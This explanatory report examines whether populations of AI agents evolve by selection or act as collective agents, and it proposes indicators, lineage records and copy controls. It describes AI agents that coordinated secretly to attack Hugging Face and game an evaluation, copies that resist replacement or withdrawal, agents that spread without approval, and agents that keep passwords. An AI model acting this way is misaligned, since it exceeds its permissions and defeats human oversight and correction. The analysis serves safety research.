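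The same doubt arises about any population of AI systems in which a harmful trait is spreading. Someone who mistakes selection for an agent may waste effort looking for a leader or plan, while someone who makes the opposite mistake may be surprised when the agent changes tactics.

### Beliefs, aims and action

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed one of the main theories of group agency. According to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026), List defines an agent as something that has states representing how things are, states representing how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on its surroundings based on both. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) note in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that a group can meet these conditions even if its members don't share beliefs or desires.

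A company usually qualifies as a collective agent. Its forecasts represent the market, its budget sets targets, and its staff act on both. Its organisational chart and voting rules combine individuals' choices into a company decision, which may be a compromise that no director ranked first.

Most populations of AI systems lack this structure. The people who copy open-weight models have no common record of what the models should achieve together and no procedure for deciding it. The company that copies its best agents' notes every Friday comes closer, because the notes hold shared information and the agents act on them. But the managers set the target, so the hundred AI agents are tools of the company, which is itself a collective agent.

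The make-up of a population can also be said to represent the world, but the information it holds is about the past. If most surviving models run on cheap hardware, for example, we can infer something about the price of computing. Suppose a government announces in June that it will ban a certain kind of agent from January. A company that reads the announcement can change its plans in December. Selection cannot favour agents that comply with the ban until the ban affects which ones people copy. If customers switch early because they have read the news, that shows foresight in the customers rather than in the population.

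Some philosophers deny that groups can have intentions. Fourie describes Velasquez's objection that a company's actions always originate in its members, and that we speak of its intentions only by analogy with our own. List answers that social scientists could not make sense of what firms, courts and states do without treating them as agents. An assessor can predict a group's behaviour without settling this dispute, since a useful analogy supports predictions as well as a literal description would. The dispute matters more for deciding who is to blame.

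### Predicting how a group responds to change

Jørgensen and colleagues treat the question as a test of prediction. The assessor builds a detailed causal model of the members and their surroundings, then a simpler one that treats the whole group as a single agent. A translation between the two specifies which states of the members correspond to each state of the group, and which interventions on the members correspond to each intervention on the group. The simpler model passes if it gives the same results as the detailed one, both without intervention and after every intervention that the translation covers.

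Interventions are necessary because a population can look purposeful when left alone. In an earlier example, retraining removed the habit of resisting replacement from 15% of copies, and the habit settled at 35% of the population. If someone pushed the share up to 60% or down to 10%, it would drift back to 35%, as if the population were aiming for that figure.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel thought that a goal-directed system could be recognised by whether it reaches the same end from different starting points and despite disturbances, as the human body does when it keeps its blood at about 90% water (Okasha 2022, *Goal Attributions in Biology*). But a marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom, so Nagel had to add a rather obscure condition to exclude it.

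Jørgensen and colleagues define an agent as something that responds rationally to a utility, a measure of how good each outcome is for it. In their main version, the agent always adopts the policy with the highest expected utility in its situation. This definition alone is too easy to satisfy, because even a stone does as well as it can if its utility is the same whatever happens. Calling the stone an agent leads to no false predictions, but also to no useful ones. An agent is therefore *non-trivial* only if its behaviour differs between at least two situations.

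Their simplest example is a common design for a learning system with two parts. The *actor* chooses an action, and the *critic* predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction, and the critic's utility depends on how accurate its predictions are, so neither part is maximising the real reward.

Suppose action A brings a reward of 5 and action B brings 8. An accurate critic predicts these numbers, and the actor chooses B. If somebody changes the environment so that A brings 10, the critic raises its prediction for A and the actor switches to A. A model with a single agent that maximises reward predicts both choices. Jørgensen and colleagues proved that this model is a valid simplification of the actor-critic system.

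The result matters for safety because a standard method of analysing incentives suggests that neither part has a reason to manipulate its surroundings, although the system as a whole does. Inspecting the actor and the critic separately would therefore miss the problem. Modelling the system as a single agent that maximises reward can also give wrong predictions. If somebody froze the critic's predictions at 5 and 8, the actor would keep choosing B after A became the better option, but the model would predict A.

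### Countries as agents

Whether a group behaves like one agent can depend on how it combines its members' choices. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, in which each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is:

*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²

Here *q* is the pollution from the citizen's own country, *Q* is the total from all five, and *a*, *b* and *d* vary from person to person. Citizens gain from some pollution at home and suffer from the total. The researchers reduced *a* for various citizens, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated how the votes would change.

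The simpler model replaces the citizens of each country with one agent whose utility has the same form. Suppose all five agents have *a* = 12, *b* = 1 and *d* = 1. Each then does best by emitting 1 unit, for a total of 5. If a campaign lowers *a* to 10 in one country, that country's pollution falls to about 0.17 units in the model. The other four countries each increase theirs to about 1.17, because a lower total makes extra pollution less harmful to them.

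To see whether the votes followed such predictions, the researchers trained a neural network to predict changes in a country's preferences from changes in its citizens' preferences. They compared the model's total error across the countries with the total error from always predicting the original result.

| Voting rule | How a country decides | Error of the one-agent model | Error of predicting no change | Effect on error |
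|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | Citizens report how much each option is worth to them, and pay for the costs that their reports impose on others | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | The middle one of the citizens' preferred levels wins | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | One citizen, drawn at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

Under the first two rules, a change in many citizens' preferences shifts the country's policy in a regular way, so it makes sense to speak of what the country wants. Under random dictator, the policy depends on who is drawn. Part of the one-agent model's failure there may come from the method, since no model could have predicted the draw. The researchers also put simplicity ahead of realism, and giving countries the same form of utility as their citizens probably helped the one-agent model.

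The example still gives the assessor a measure of degree, which List's conditions do not. AI agents that pool their findings and act on a majority vote may be highly predictable as one agent. The same agents might be much less predictable as one agent if they took turns controlling a shared account in random order.

### Ruling out a collective agent

Jørgensen and colleagues also proved that a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if each member's policy is fixed, whatever happens to the payoffs or to the other members' policies, and if the simpler model preserves every difference in the circumstances that the group's decision depends on. The proof assumes that the simpler model is valid and that every possible change to it corresponds to some change in the members.

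Suppose a thousand spam filters block every message with an attachment and no others. They react to each message, but they will not become more lenient if blocking starts to drive away their owner's customers, and no number of them forms an agent that would. Without the condition about preserving differences, the simpler model could leave out which messages had attachments, and an increase in attachments would then make the filters seem to have become stricter even though their policy had not changed.

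This result applies to fewer populations of AI agents than one might hope. Many agents revise their own notes or change their plans in response to one another, so their policies are not fixed. Even when every agent's policy is fixed, selection changes the mix of policies in the population as the payoffs change. To find out whether such a population is an agent, an assessor has to test the predictions.

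### Unity of purpose

Biologists often explain a trait by treating the organism as if it were an agent with a goal, for example by saying that a cactus grows spines to protect itself from animals. In his 2018 book, which Wilson reviews in *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha argues that this is appropriate only if the organism has *unity of purpose*. This means that its traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, the organism's fitness.

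Some plants have traits that break this rule. Genes in their mitochondria can make the plant's male parts sterile. Sterility makes sense as a goal of those genes, because it helps them reach later generations, but not as a goal of the plant. Groups have this problem more often, since their members compete with one another. Okasha therefore accepts a group as an agent only when it resembles a superorganism, such as a honeybee colony.

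The AI agents in an earlier example that claimed credit for their colleagues' work would fail this requirement, because the habit gets each agent copied more often, but companies where it is more common grow more slowly. Identical copies of an agent can also fail. A thousand copies may each be told to finish their own task first, and then they compete for the same computers even though their instructions are identical.

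Okasha distinguishes between treating an evolved organism as an agent and treating natural selection itself as one, and thinks the second often leads to confusion. The evolution of salmon has no destination, unlike a salmon swimming back to the stream where it hatched.

Wilson objects that unity comes in degrees. We treat people as agents even though their desires conflict, and one could even describe the sterile plant as an agent that tolerates some interference from its mitochondria. This is a good objection to making unity of purpose a strict requirement. But conflict among members is still a useful sign of where a one-agent model is likely to fail, and the causal test can measure how large the model's errors are.

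### A population that makes itself worse off

Selection can take a population to an outcome that no agent pursuing the population's success would choose. The standard illustration is the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose AI agents meet in random pairs and receive these payoffs:

| | The other agent cooperates | The other agent defects |
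|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

If 90% of the agents cooperate, the average payoffs are:

cooperators: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7

defectors: 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6

whole population: 0.9 × 2.7 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 2.89

Now let every agent leave exact copies in proportion to its payoff.

| Generation | Share that cooperates | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.89 |
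| 2 | 75% | 2.69 |
| 4 | 48% | 2.21 |
| 6 | 16% | 1.45 |
| 8 | 0.7% | 1.02 |

The average payoff falls towards 1, which Fisher's theorem permits. A group trying to raise its average payoff would have moved towards full cooperation, because the average rises with each additional cooperator and reaches 3 when all members cooperate.

The one-agent model fails even if we suppose that the population's goal is to have as many defectors as possible. That goal fits the table, but not what happens when the game changes. Suppose the operator cuts the payoff for exploiting a cooperator from 5 to 2. In a population with 90% cooperators, cooperators then earn 2.7 and defectors 1.9, so cooperation spreads and the average payoff rises towards 3.

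An observer who saw only this version could wrongly conclude that the population was pursuing its own good. If the same game starts with 20% cooperators, they earn 0.6 and defectors earn 1.2, so cooperation dies out. A group that pursued the highest average payoff would end up cooperating from either starting point. The copying rule is enough to predict all three outcomes without assuming that the population has a goal.

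Real language models may not follow this path. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents played a similar repeated game, and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Claude agents kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. GPT-4 agents started at about 70% and cooperated less over time, while Gemini agents often cooperated less than 60% of the time.

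Repeated play lets agents return favours, unlike single encounters between random pairs. Lasting cooperation would not make the Claude agents a collective agent, since agents that each tend to cooperate could produce it without the group having a goal.

### How selection can build a collective agent

Selection has nevertheless produced groups that act as one. Bodies consist of cells whose ancestors lived separately, and a honeybee colony consists of insects that mostly leave reproduction to the queen. Biologists call the formation of such groups an *evolutionary transition in individuality*. According to Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, the groups themselves must come to meet the conditions for natural selection, which include differing from one another and leaving offspring groups that resemble them.

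One group displacing another is not enough. Rainey compares one human society replacing another to grey squirrels replacing red ones in parts of the United Kingdom. The successful society expands, but it does not produce offspring societies the way a beehive produces offspring colonies.

Copying whole groups can reverse the result of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the agents work in closed teams of equal size, and only one team in ten consists of cooperators. Members of those teams earn 3 each, while members of the other teams, all defectors, earn 1. If the company copies whole teams in proportion to their earnings, the ratio of cooperative teams to the others triples each generation:

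1:9 → 1:3 → 1:1 → 3:1 → 9:1

Cooperators go from 10% to 90% of the population in four generations. With the same payoffs, they were nearly eliminated in eight generations when the company copied individuals. The result depends on keeping the teams closed. If managers also copied the most successful individuals within each team, a single defector that got into a cooperative team would leave more copies than its colleagues.

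This can begin even if groups cannot reproduce by themselves, because outside circumstances can divide and copy them, which Rainey calls *ecological scaffolding*. In an experiment that Rainey reports, researchers filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of red and green fluorescent bacteria, a mixture that looks yellow. The green bacteria grew faster. Every 48 hours, the researchers picked 30 communities and started two new ones from each, each with about 100 cells. When they picked at random, green bacteria had taken over every community after 35 rounds, but yellow communities persisted when they picked those closest to an even mixture.

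One could predict the second result by supposing that each community aimed to be yellow, but only the researchers had that aim. At the start, the two kinds of bacteria had no interactions that could correct an uneven mixture. Rainey expects that continued selection would favour such interactions. These interactions did evolve in mathematical models, and offspring communities continued to resemble their parents after the outside selection stopped. A community that restored its own mixture would be a better candidate for a collective agent, although it might still be more like the marble in the bowl than an agent.

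A company that copies whole teams of AI agents provides the same kind of scaffolding. To find out how far the teams have become units in their own right, the company could temporarily stop selecting among them, allow individual agents to be copied, and see whether the teams still restrain defectors.

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) considers how such a transition might happen to businesses, which vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. If AI systems came to hold a firm's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions, somebody could copy those systems to a new site and recruit staff around them, and the new firm would resemble its parent. Competition could then favour the firms that reproduced most reliably, and people might keep their jobs only if they followed the AI systems' routines. Rainey compares these workers' position to that of mitochondria,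 which descend from independent bacteria and have lost most of their genes and their control over the cell.

Rainey calls this analysis speculative. It also treats today's large language models as systems that persist through retraining but do not reproduce, which describes closed models better than open-weight ones. Open-weight models already have large families of descendant models, but a transition would require families of groups, and a merged or fine-tuned model does not bring a whole organisation with it.

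### The Hugging Face incident

AI agents can also begin to act together without any of this history. OpenAI had intended the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 to work separately, but they found a way to leave one another messages. *The Hermon Moment* (Grinbaum, 2026), drawing on METR's investigation, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. They developed conventions for claiming shared resources and calling a halt, and some became coordinators that assigned work to others.

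Language models learn about promises, vetoes and teams from human writing, and the messages let these agents apply what they had learned within a single set of evaluations. They could therefore work as a team without anyone having copied cooperative groups over many generations, and without cooperative agents first leaving more copies than others. The conventions did spread as agents imitated one another, so selection may have acted on the conventions.

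The group met List's conditions to some extent. Its message board held shared information, it had joint projects, and hundreds of agents acted on them. When a coordinator disappeared, others could take over its work. Some agents risked ending their own runs to get information for the rest. When one agent that had promised to do so tried to put it off, another reminded it of the commitment, and the first agent decided in its reasoning to keep its word.

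The collective was far from united in purpose. Some agents disobeyed, and the group had no settled procedure for making decisions. One prominent coordinator assigned many tasks but was not the main coordinator of the attack. Grinbaum concludes that the collective was less than a corporate agent but more than the sum of its members, because agents treated its rules as reasons to act. Grinbaum also warns that the reasons the agents wrote down may not have caused their behaviour.

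These records show what the group did in one set of circumstances, so they cannot replace the causal test. Researchers could run a version of that test in a closed simulation. The agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, so researchers could tell a few of them and watch whether the others kept searching. A single agent with this aim would stop searching once it had the answer. If the informed agents stopped and the rest carried on, a model of many separate agents would predict the group's behavior better than a model of one agent.

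Removing the most active coordinator would be less informative. If the work continued, that would show that the group doesn't depend on one leader, but not that it is a collective agent, since a market also carries on after its largest trader leaves.

In 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents that posed an obvious risk. The Hugging Face incident is now a serious candidate for such an example, although the evidence fits a loose, short-lived collective agent better than a unified one.

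### Processes without an agent

Several accounts of AI risk do not involve a collective agent. In 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch introduced the term *robust agent-agnostic process* for a process that leads to much the same result whoever takes part in it, because others replace anyone who drops out. In Critch's main example, companies automate one job after another, including management, and trade more and more with each other. Eventually their production uses up resources that people need to survive. A director who refused to automate would lose business to a rival, and the overall result would hardly change.

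*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, examines why institutions serve people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have a reason to consider what people want. If AI systems take over these roles, that reason weakens. People could then gradually lose influence even if no AI system tried to seize power.

Both processes could happen without natural selection. Managers might all automate because they face the same prices, even if no company failed and none copied another. Selection would add to the pressure to automate if cautious companies went bankrupt and new ones imitated those that remained.

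Some agentless processes are much too fast for selection. On May 6, 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. According to Hammond and colleagues, later studies concluded that high-speed trading algorithms did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market. The algorithms were reacting to prices that other traders were changing, and none had time to become more common by being copied more than its rivals.

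The model of the five polluting countries shows how agents can together form a process that is not itself an agent. When each country makes its best response to the others, each emits 1 unit and gets a utility of 12 − 1 − 25 = −14. If they all emitted only 0.23 units, each would get about +1.4. Each country pursues its own interest, but the group does not act on the interest its members share. An assessor might likewise find that each AI company is well described as an agent and that the industry is not.

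Hammond and colleagues list *selection pressures* and *emergent agency* as separate risk factors. The first concerns individual agents, which may become more deceitful or aggressive if competition rewards those traits. The second concerns abilities and goals that appear only in a group. For example, no single termite has a plan for a mound, but we can predict what the colony does by treating it as having the goal of building one.

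Their hypothetical AI example is a set of moderation bots on a social network. Each bot only filters unpopular content or tries to increase engagement, yet together they steadily shift users' political views. Whether this shift is a collective goal depends on what happens after an intervention, such as changing the network's rules so that political posts no longer increase engagement. If the shift then stopped, it was a side effect. If the bots found other ways to keep it going, there would start to be a case for modeling them as a collective agent.

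### What each model implies

The choice of model affects what evidence an assessor should collect, what might reduce the harm, and who should answer for it.

| Model | Evidence for it | What to change | Who could be responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Variants with the trait leave more copies, and the copies inherit it | Which variants get copied, and what earns them copies | People who set the criteria or could stop the copying |
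| Agentless process | The result survives the replacement of participants but changes with the rules or incentives | Rules and incentives for all participants, or the speed at which they interact | The participants jointly, and authorities able to change the rules |
| Collective agent | One set of goals predicts how the group responds to new obstacles and information | The group's communication, shared memory and way of making decisions | Its operators, and the group itself only if it can be held to account |

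For selection pressures, Hammond and colleagues recommend training environments that reward cooperation, tests with many kinds of partner, and simulations of what competition favours. For emergent agency, they recommend testing groups as well as single agents, and developing ways to monitor and intervene in a collective. They expect some remedies to work for both. After the 2010 crash, a natural remedy was to interrupt trading when prices moved too fast, which works whether or not anyone intended the movement.

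A remedy can fail if we mistake selection for a collective agent, or the reverse. Withdrawing the most deceitful agent will achieve little if customers keep rewarding deceit, because another variant will take its place. Cutting off one reward may be enough to reverse selection, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but a collective agent that understood the change could look for another way to reach its goal. Closing the agents' communication channel would hinder a group like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but not the spread of a trait that thousands of users separately prefer.

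Responsibility is hardest to assign when the group that causes the harm is not itself an agent. Fourie cites the philosopher Virginia Held's view that a random collection of people cannot be morally responsible, whereas a collective with a decision procedure can be. By this standard, a population that has merely changed through selection is not responsible for anything. The group that attacked Hugging Face probably isn't responsible either, since it never had a settled way of deciding what to do.

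This does not excuse the people involved. Fourie separates legal from moral agency, and points out that a corporation can own property and be sued in its own name whether or not philosophers consider it a moral agent. A court can therefore consider an operator's liability without deciding whether the operator's AI agents had formed a collective. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, arguing that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

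Foreseeability is harder to establish when a trait spreads through many small choices. Each user who copies a slightly manipulative model may have a good reason and see no harm. The organisation best placed to stop the spread may be a hosting site or a regulator that made none of the copies. It has less excuse for doing nothing once someone has measured the trend and shown it the result.

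## Watching for selection and changing its direction

An assessor can measure a harmful trend without knowing what any AI system intends, by recording which systems descend from which, counting copies and testing repeatedly for one trait. For example, the coding agent keeps old passwords because they help it finish jobs faster. Six indicators would help show whether selection is spreading this habit.

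### Six indicators of selection

| Indicator | Data needed | Who holds them | Sign of trouble | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of copies made without human approval | Start-up logs that record who or what approved each copy | Operators and cloud providers | The share keeps rising, or copies appear on computers that nobody assigned | Ordinary software adds copies at busy times and removes them later |
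| Persistence across descendants | Records of descent, and the same test on parents and descendants | Developers and model-hosting sites | Descendants keep the habit after edits meant to remove it | Unrelated agents have the habit too, because they use the same model |
| Covariance between the trait and spread | A test result and a count of copies for each variant over a fixed period | Operators have the counts, testers the results | It stays positive over several generations and among many separate buyers | Chance, or a link with another trait that buyers want |
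| Correction rate needed to hold the trait level | Numbers of copies retrained, edited or deleted because of the habit | Developers and operators | Each quarter takes more correction to keep the same level | Better detection finds cases that people used to miss |
| Number and independence of selectors | Who chose each copy, and what guided the choice | Hosting sites, sellers and large buyers | Many independent selectors favour the habit, and nobody can overrule them | Thousands of accounts follow one default setting |
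| Survival after withdrawal | Counts of running copies before and after the order, by variant | Cloud providers and operators; nobody, for copies kept offline | The habit is more common among survivors than it was before | Some owners install updates slowly |

Approval needs a definition, because people often approve a rule and leave software to make the copies. If a company allows up to 50 copies at busy times, only copies beyond the fiftieth lack approval. Running time matters as well as the number of copies started. If 2% of copies start without approval but run 50 times as long as the others, they use about half of the computing time.

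Persistence is easiest to read as a rate per generation. If 95% of copies keep the habit each time, about 60% of lines of descent still have it after ten generations. If 70% keep it, about 3% do. The assessor also needs a comparison group. If 60% of an agent's descendants keep old passwords, but 55% of unrelated agents on the same model do too, the habit more likely comes from the model than from inheritance.

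The covariance is the selection term of the Price equation. A count of agents with the trait is a poor substitute for it because, as Harris (2026) points out in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, programs without a trait can also produce descendants that have it. Suppose the number of agents that keep passwords rises from 100 to 130, but 40 of the 130 had parents that didn't keep them. The original 100 then left only 90 successors that keep passwords, and the growth came from the other 40, perhaps because of a careless update.

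The correction rate can mislead in the other direction. The break-even rate falls as a trait becomes common, so a lighter correction workload is a good sign only if the trait's share is steady or falling.

For the number of selectors, a plain count is too generous when a few of them make most of the choices. A better figure is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. If one platform makes 80% of the choices and 40 firms make 0.5% each, the effective number is:

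1/(0.8² + 40 × 0.005²) ≈ 1.6

With so few effective selectors, an apparent trend may reflect one manager's taste, and one manager could end it. Chance is a poor explanation for a trend across thousands of selectors, but nobody can stop such a trend alone.

Assessors need the same care when interpreting which copies survive withdrawal. Suppose a provider withdraws 10,000 copies of an agent, 1,000 of which keep passwords, and 200 copies are still running a month later. If 60 of those 200 keep passwords, then 6% of the copies that keep passwords survived, compared with 1.6% of the rest. The difference could reflect selection for resisting withdrawal, but it could also arise because customers who neglect updates are more likely to let agents keep passwords. The assessor should therefore compare copies that have the same owner.

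Few organisations could calculate all six alone. An operator may know only how many copies it runs, and a tester only how they behave. Data about selection during training are the hardest for outsiders to get. After the Hugging Face incident, according to The Decoder, METR called for investigations to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs that reinforced it. Independent researchers would need deep access to the developer's records to find out.

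### Selection without a plan

A small experiment shows how these indicators behave when there is certainly no plan to find. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, put 20 agents at a time through 25 rounds of hard arithmetic. All used the same Claude model and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads first. Every answer earned an agent 100 units of currency. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In another, wrong answers had no penalty, but each *token* (a word or piece of a word) the agent wrote cost 1 unit.

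When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, with a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents had no memory, could not communicate, and never learned the market's rules or how well they had done. The model that reworded the prompts did not know the rules either. For comparison, the researchers ran a third version without money, in which they removed two agents at random each round and copied random survivors.

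The table gives averages over ten runs of each version.

| Version | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer | Founding lineages left, out of 20 | Share of the largest lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Tokens cost money | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| No selection | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

Charging agents for tokens nearly destroyed accuracy, although no rule rewarded wrong answers. Agents that wrote out their working were right more often but went bankrupt sooner, so prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" took over. Inaccuracy spread in this market through trait hitchhiking, since the agents that saved tokens by not writing out their working were also wrong more often.

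The version without selection is as useful as the two markets, because it shows a change that could be mistaken for the effect of selection. Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points there, probably because the model that reworded the prompts tended to make them more elaborate, although ten runs were too few to rule out chance. This suggests that about half of the first market's rise, from 37% to 94%, could have happened without selection. That estimate is rough, because the version without selection replaced agents more often than the first market did. In the second market, selection probably had a larger effect than the fall from 37% to 10% suggests, since it also had to overcome the drift towards longer answers.

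Two-thirds of the founding lineages also disappeared when nothing favoured any of them, so a shrinking number of lineages is weak evidence of selection. The stronger evidence from the second market was that in eight of ten runs every final agent descended from one founder, which never happened without selection.

The arithmetic and market rules were artificial, and the researchers used only one model. But they set up little beyond the conditions for evolution, and the population still acquired a trait that no agent sought and no rule rewarded.

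### Indicators of a collective agent

To look for a collective agent, an assessor needs different data, mostly messages, shared files and records of who assigned work to whom. The operator usually holds these, if anyone does. The signs are shared plans, delegation, members that give something up for the group's benefit, and compensation. In compensation, when some members are removed, the others change what they do to restore a result.

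Five agents might have to search 100 files for a document, 20 files each. If the operator removes one agent and the other four divide its 20 files among themselves instead of stopping after their own 80, the system has compensated for the loss. This would likely be a false alarm if a program automatically reassigns unfinished work. If somebody gave the agents the document, agents with a shared goal would stop searching, but the program would keep assigning the remaining files.

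The Hugging Face incident shows how hard it is to tell from records alone whether other agents compensate when a coordinator's run ends. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that one coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. Of 30 agents they picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply once the runs of the attack's main coordinators had ended, which suggests that the others did not fully replace them. But many other agents' runs ended too, and the attack had not produced what the group wanted, so a group sensibly pursuing its goal might also have moved on.

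Statistics can help when there are too many messages to read. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) tests for *synergy*, which is information about a group's future that its members carry jointly. For example, suppose two agents each choose door A or door B and succeed only if they choose different doors. Success can be predicted perfectly from both choices together, but not from either one alone. In the paper's experiments, changing the agents' prompts could move a group from spurious or misdirected synergy to stable coordination on its task. A high synergy score is therefore a reason to run the intervention test of Jørgensen and colleagues, not a substitute for it.

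A failed intervention test is not conclusive either. Jørgensen and colleagues show that a group may not count as an agent if rationality means making the best response to everyone else, but may count as one under another definition. They suggest that the choice of definition may matter especially for AI agents that interact with their own copies or can read one another's weights.

A population can show one set of indicators without the other. In Pilgrim and colleagues' second market, agents inherited traits through prompts and terse agents spread, but there were no messages, plans or delegated tasks. Conversely, if a company reset a team of agents to the same template every night, the agents might share plans, divide work and cover for missing members, but no variant would leave more copies than another.

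### Lineage records and release thresholds

Most of the six selection indicators depend on knowing which agent came from which. Rana and Singh would therefore require developers of high-impact agents to keep *lineage records* that cover system prompts, memories, tool libraries, adapters, merges, deployment settings and the reward models used in training. An entry for a coding agent might list its parents, the change made, who approved it, the agent's result on a password test, the number of copies and the date of withdrawal.

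*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) describes something close to this for agents in credit decisions. Software may rewrite the agents' instructions and their use of tools, but not the model's weights. Each version has a digest, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if anyone alters them. The log entries are linked, so deleting or reordering entries breaks the chain. All 540 logs from the experiments, with 43,814 entries, passed this check.

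The paper also explains why changes to weights are harder to supervise than changes to prompts. A reviewer can compare two versions of a prompt line by line but cannot divide a change to the weights into named edits. Even a perfect record of the files does not guarantee the same behaviour, because the company hosting the model may change it, or a tool may return different data. The remedy is to keep the model's version and settings constant, save the tools' responses and regularly rerun a standard set of prompts.

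Records also depend on people being willing to keep them. Someone who copies another company's agent can delete its history, so some developers hide a mark in the files. *What Survives Self-Evolution* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such marks survive when software repeatedly rewrites a copied agent to improve it. In one set of tests, one published mark survived in none of 12 copies and another in five of 12. A mark the researchers designed for this purpose remained detectable in 62 of 76 copies. The result depended heavily on which model did the rewriting, and someone who knows how the mark works can remove it without any measurable drawback. Marks can therefore help trace careless copying, but a missing mark does not show that two agents are unrelated.

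Rana and Singh would also link release decisions to six conditions:

- Agents do not acquire cloud computing by themselves.
- Agents do not deploy themselves without supervision.
- Every variant carries a signature, and the developer can revoke it.
- Agents run in sandboxes.
- An independent party logs high-risk uses of tools.
- The agent passes shutdown tests, planned in advance, in conditions unlike those of its training.

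These six thresholds are mostly yes-or-no rules rather than numerical limits, which makes them easier to audit. They are best suited to agents that copy themselves and could miss selection through customers' choices. A flattering chatbot could satisfy all six and still spread because lonely users choose it. To catch that case, a release rule would also have to cover the trend, for example by requiring an investigation when the covariance between flattery and spread stays positive for three periods in a row.

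### What safety frameworks and laws already require

Existing rules cover parts of this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies. Nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but only some evaluate autonomous replication, by which METR means a model's ability to copy itself across servers, manage its own deployment and earn money to keep running. Such a test measures what one model can do, so it would not detect a trait that spreads because people copy the models that have it.

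The frameworks have other weaknesses. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading companies had published fuller versions, but that these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. Without that authority, even a good indicator might not lead to action.

California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework. The framework must describe how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

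In the preamble to the EU's AI Act, *Recital 110* (European Commission) lists models that copy themselves or train other models among the risks that need attention. A recital explains a law but does not itself impose a duty. The European Commission has also said that the Act's rules for AI systems and general-purpose models apply to AI agents, although the Act does not define agents separately.

A voluntary code for providers of the most capable models gives more detail. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the relevant chapter covers risk assessment, safety frameworks, security and incident reporting. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers who follow the code must always assess four risks, including loss of control. They must consider a model's propensities, tools and access as well as its capabilities. According to METR's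 excerpt, the code's risk levels must be measurable and may include propensities.

A provider could use this assessment to test for a habit such as keeping passwords, but it does not count which variants leave more descendants. Rana and Singh criticize current frameworks more generally, saying that they do not by themselves identify when a single system becomes a population of persistent, modifiable agents. The easiest improvement may be to add counts of copies and records of descent to companies' existing assessments.

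### Controlling copying

Measuring selection is useful only if someone can act on the results. In the abstract of their original paper (reproduced by The Living Library), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose to gate replication, treat model variants as genetic material and reshape selection pressures. These measures would change copying, inheritance and selection, respectively.

Under *gated replication*, a new copy can start only with permission. For example, a cloud provider might refuse to run an agent unless its operator has authorised that copy. A gate slows every variant, including those with harmful traits that nobody has discovered. It is also the most direct defence against agents that copy themselves.

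Asking a person to approve every copy would be slow. If a company starts 10,000 copies a day and each decision takes 30 seconds, that is 83 hours of work a day, and tired staff will soon approve everything. It is more practical to approve a limited batch, such as up to 50 copies for up to two hours. An agent that needed more than 50 copies would have to stop and ask.

The hardest question is how far central control should extend. Under the complete control that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want, people would need permission to download, run or modify open-weight models that they can now use freely. The models would no longer be open in any useful sense. Small firms and researchers would lose cheap access, and whoever granted permission could refuse it to competitors.

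A narrower gate would apply only to copies that AI agents start themselves, and cloud providers and hosting sites would enforce it. Most open-weight users would notice little difference. This version would reduce the number of places where a lineage can grow, but anyone with enough hardware could still run self-copying agents in private.

### Controlling inheritance

A company can also let agents multiply but stop harmful traits from passing to the copies. The simplest way is to start each new agent from a clean template, but this discards any useful lessons the old agent had learned. A compromise is to copy only the notes that a reviewer has approved, which works as long as the reviewer can recognise a harmful note.

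If variants are revocable, a developer can correct a problem after release. Each variant carries a digital signature, and computers check a list of revoked signatures before they start it. If the developer discovers that a variant keeps passwords, it adds that variant's signature to the list, and new copies no longer start. Lineage records then show which later variants came from the revoked one.

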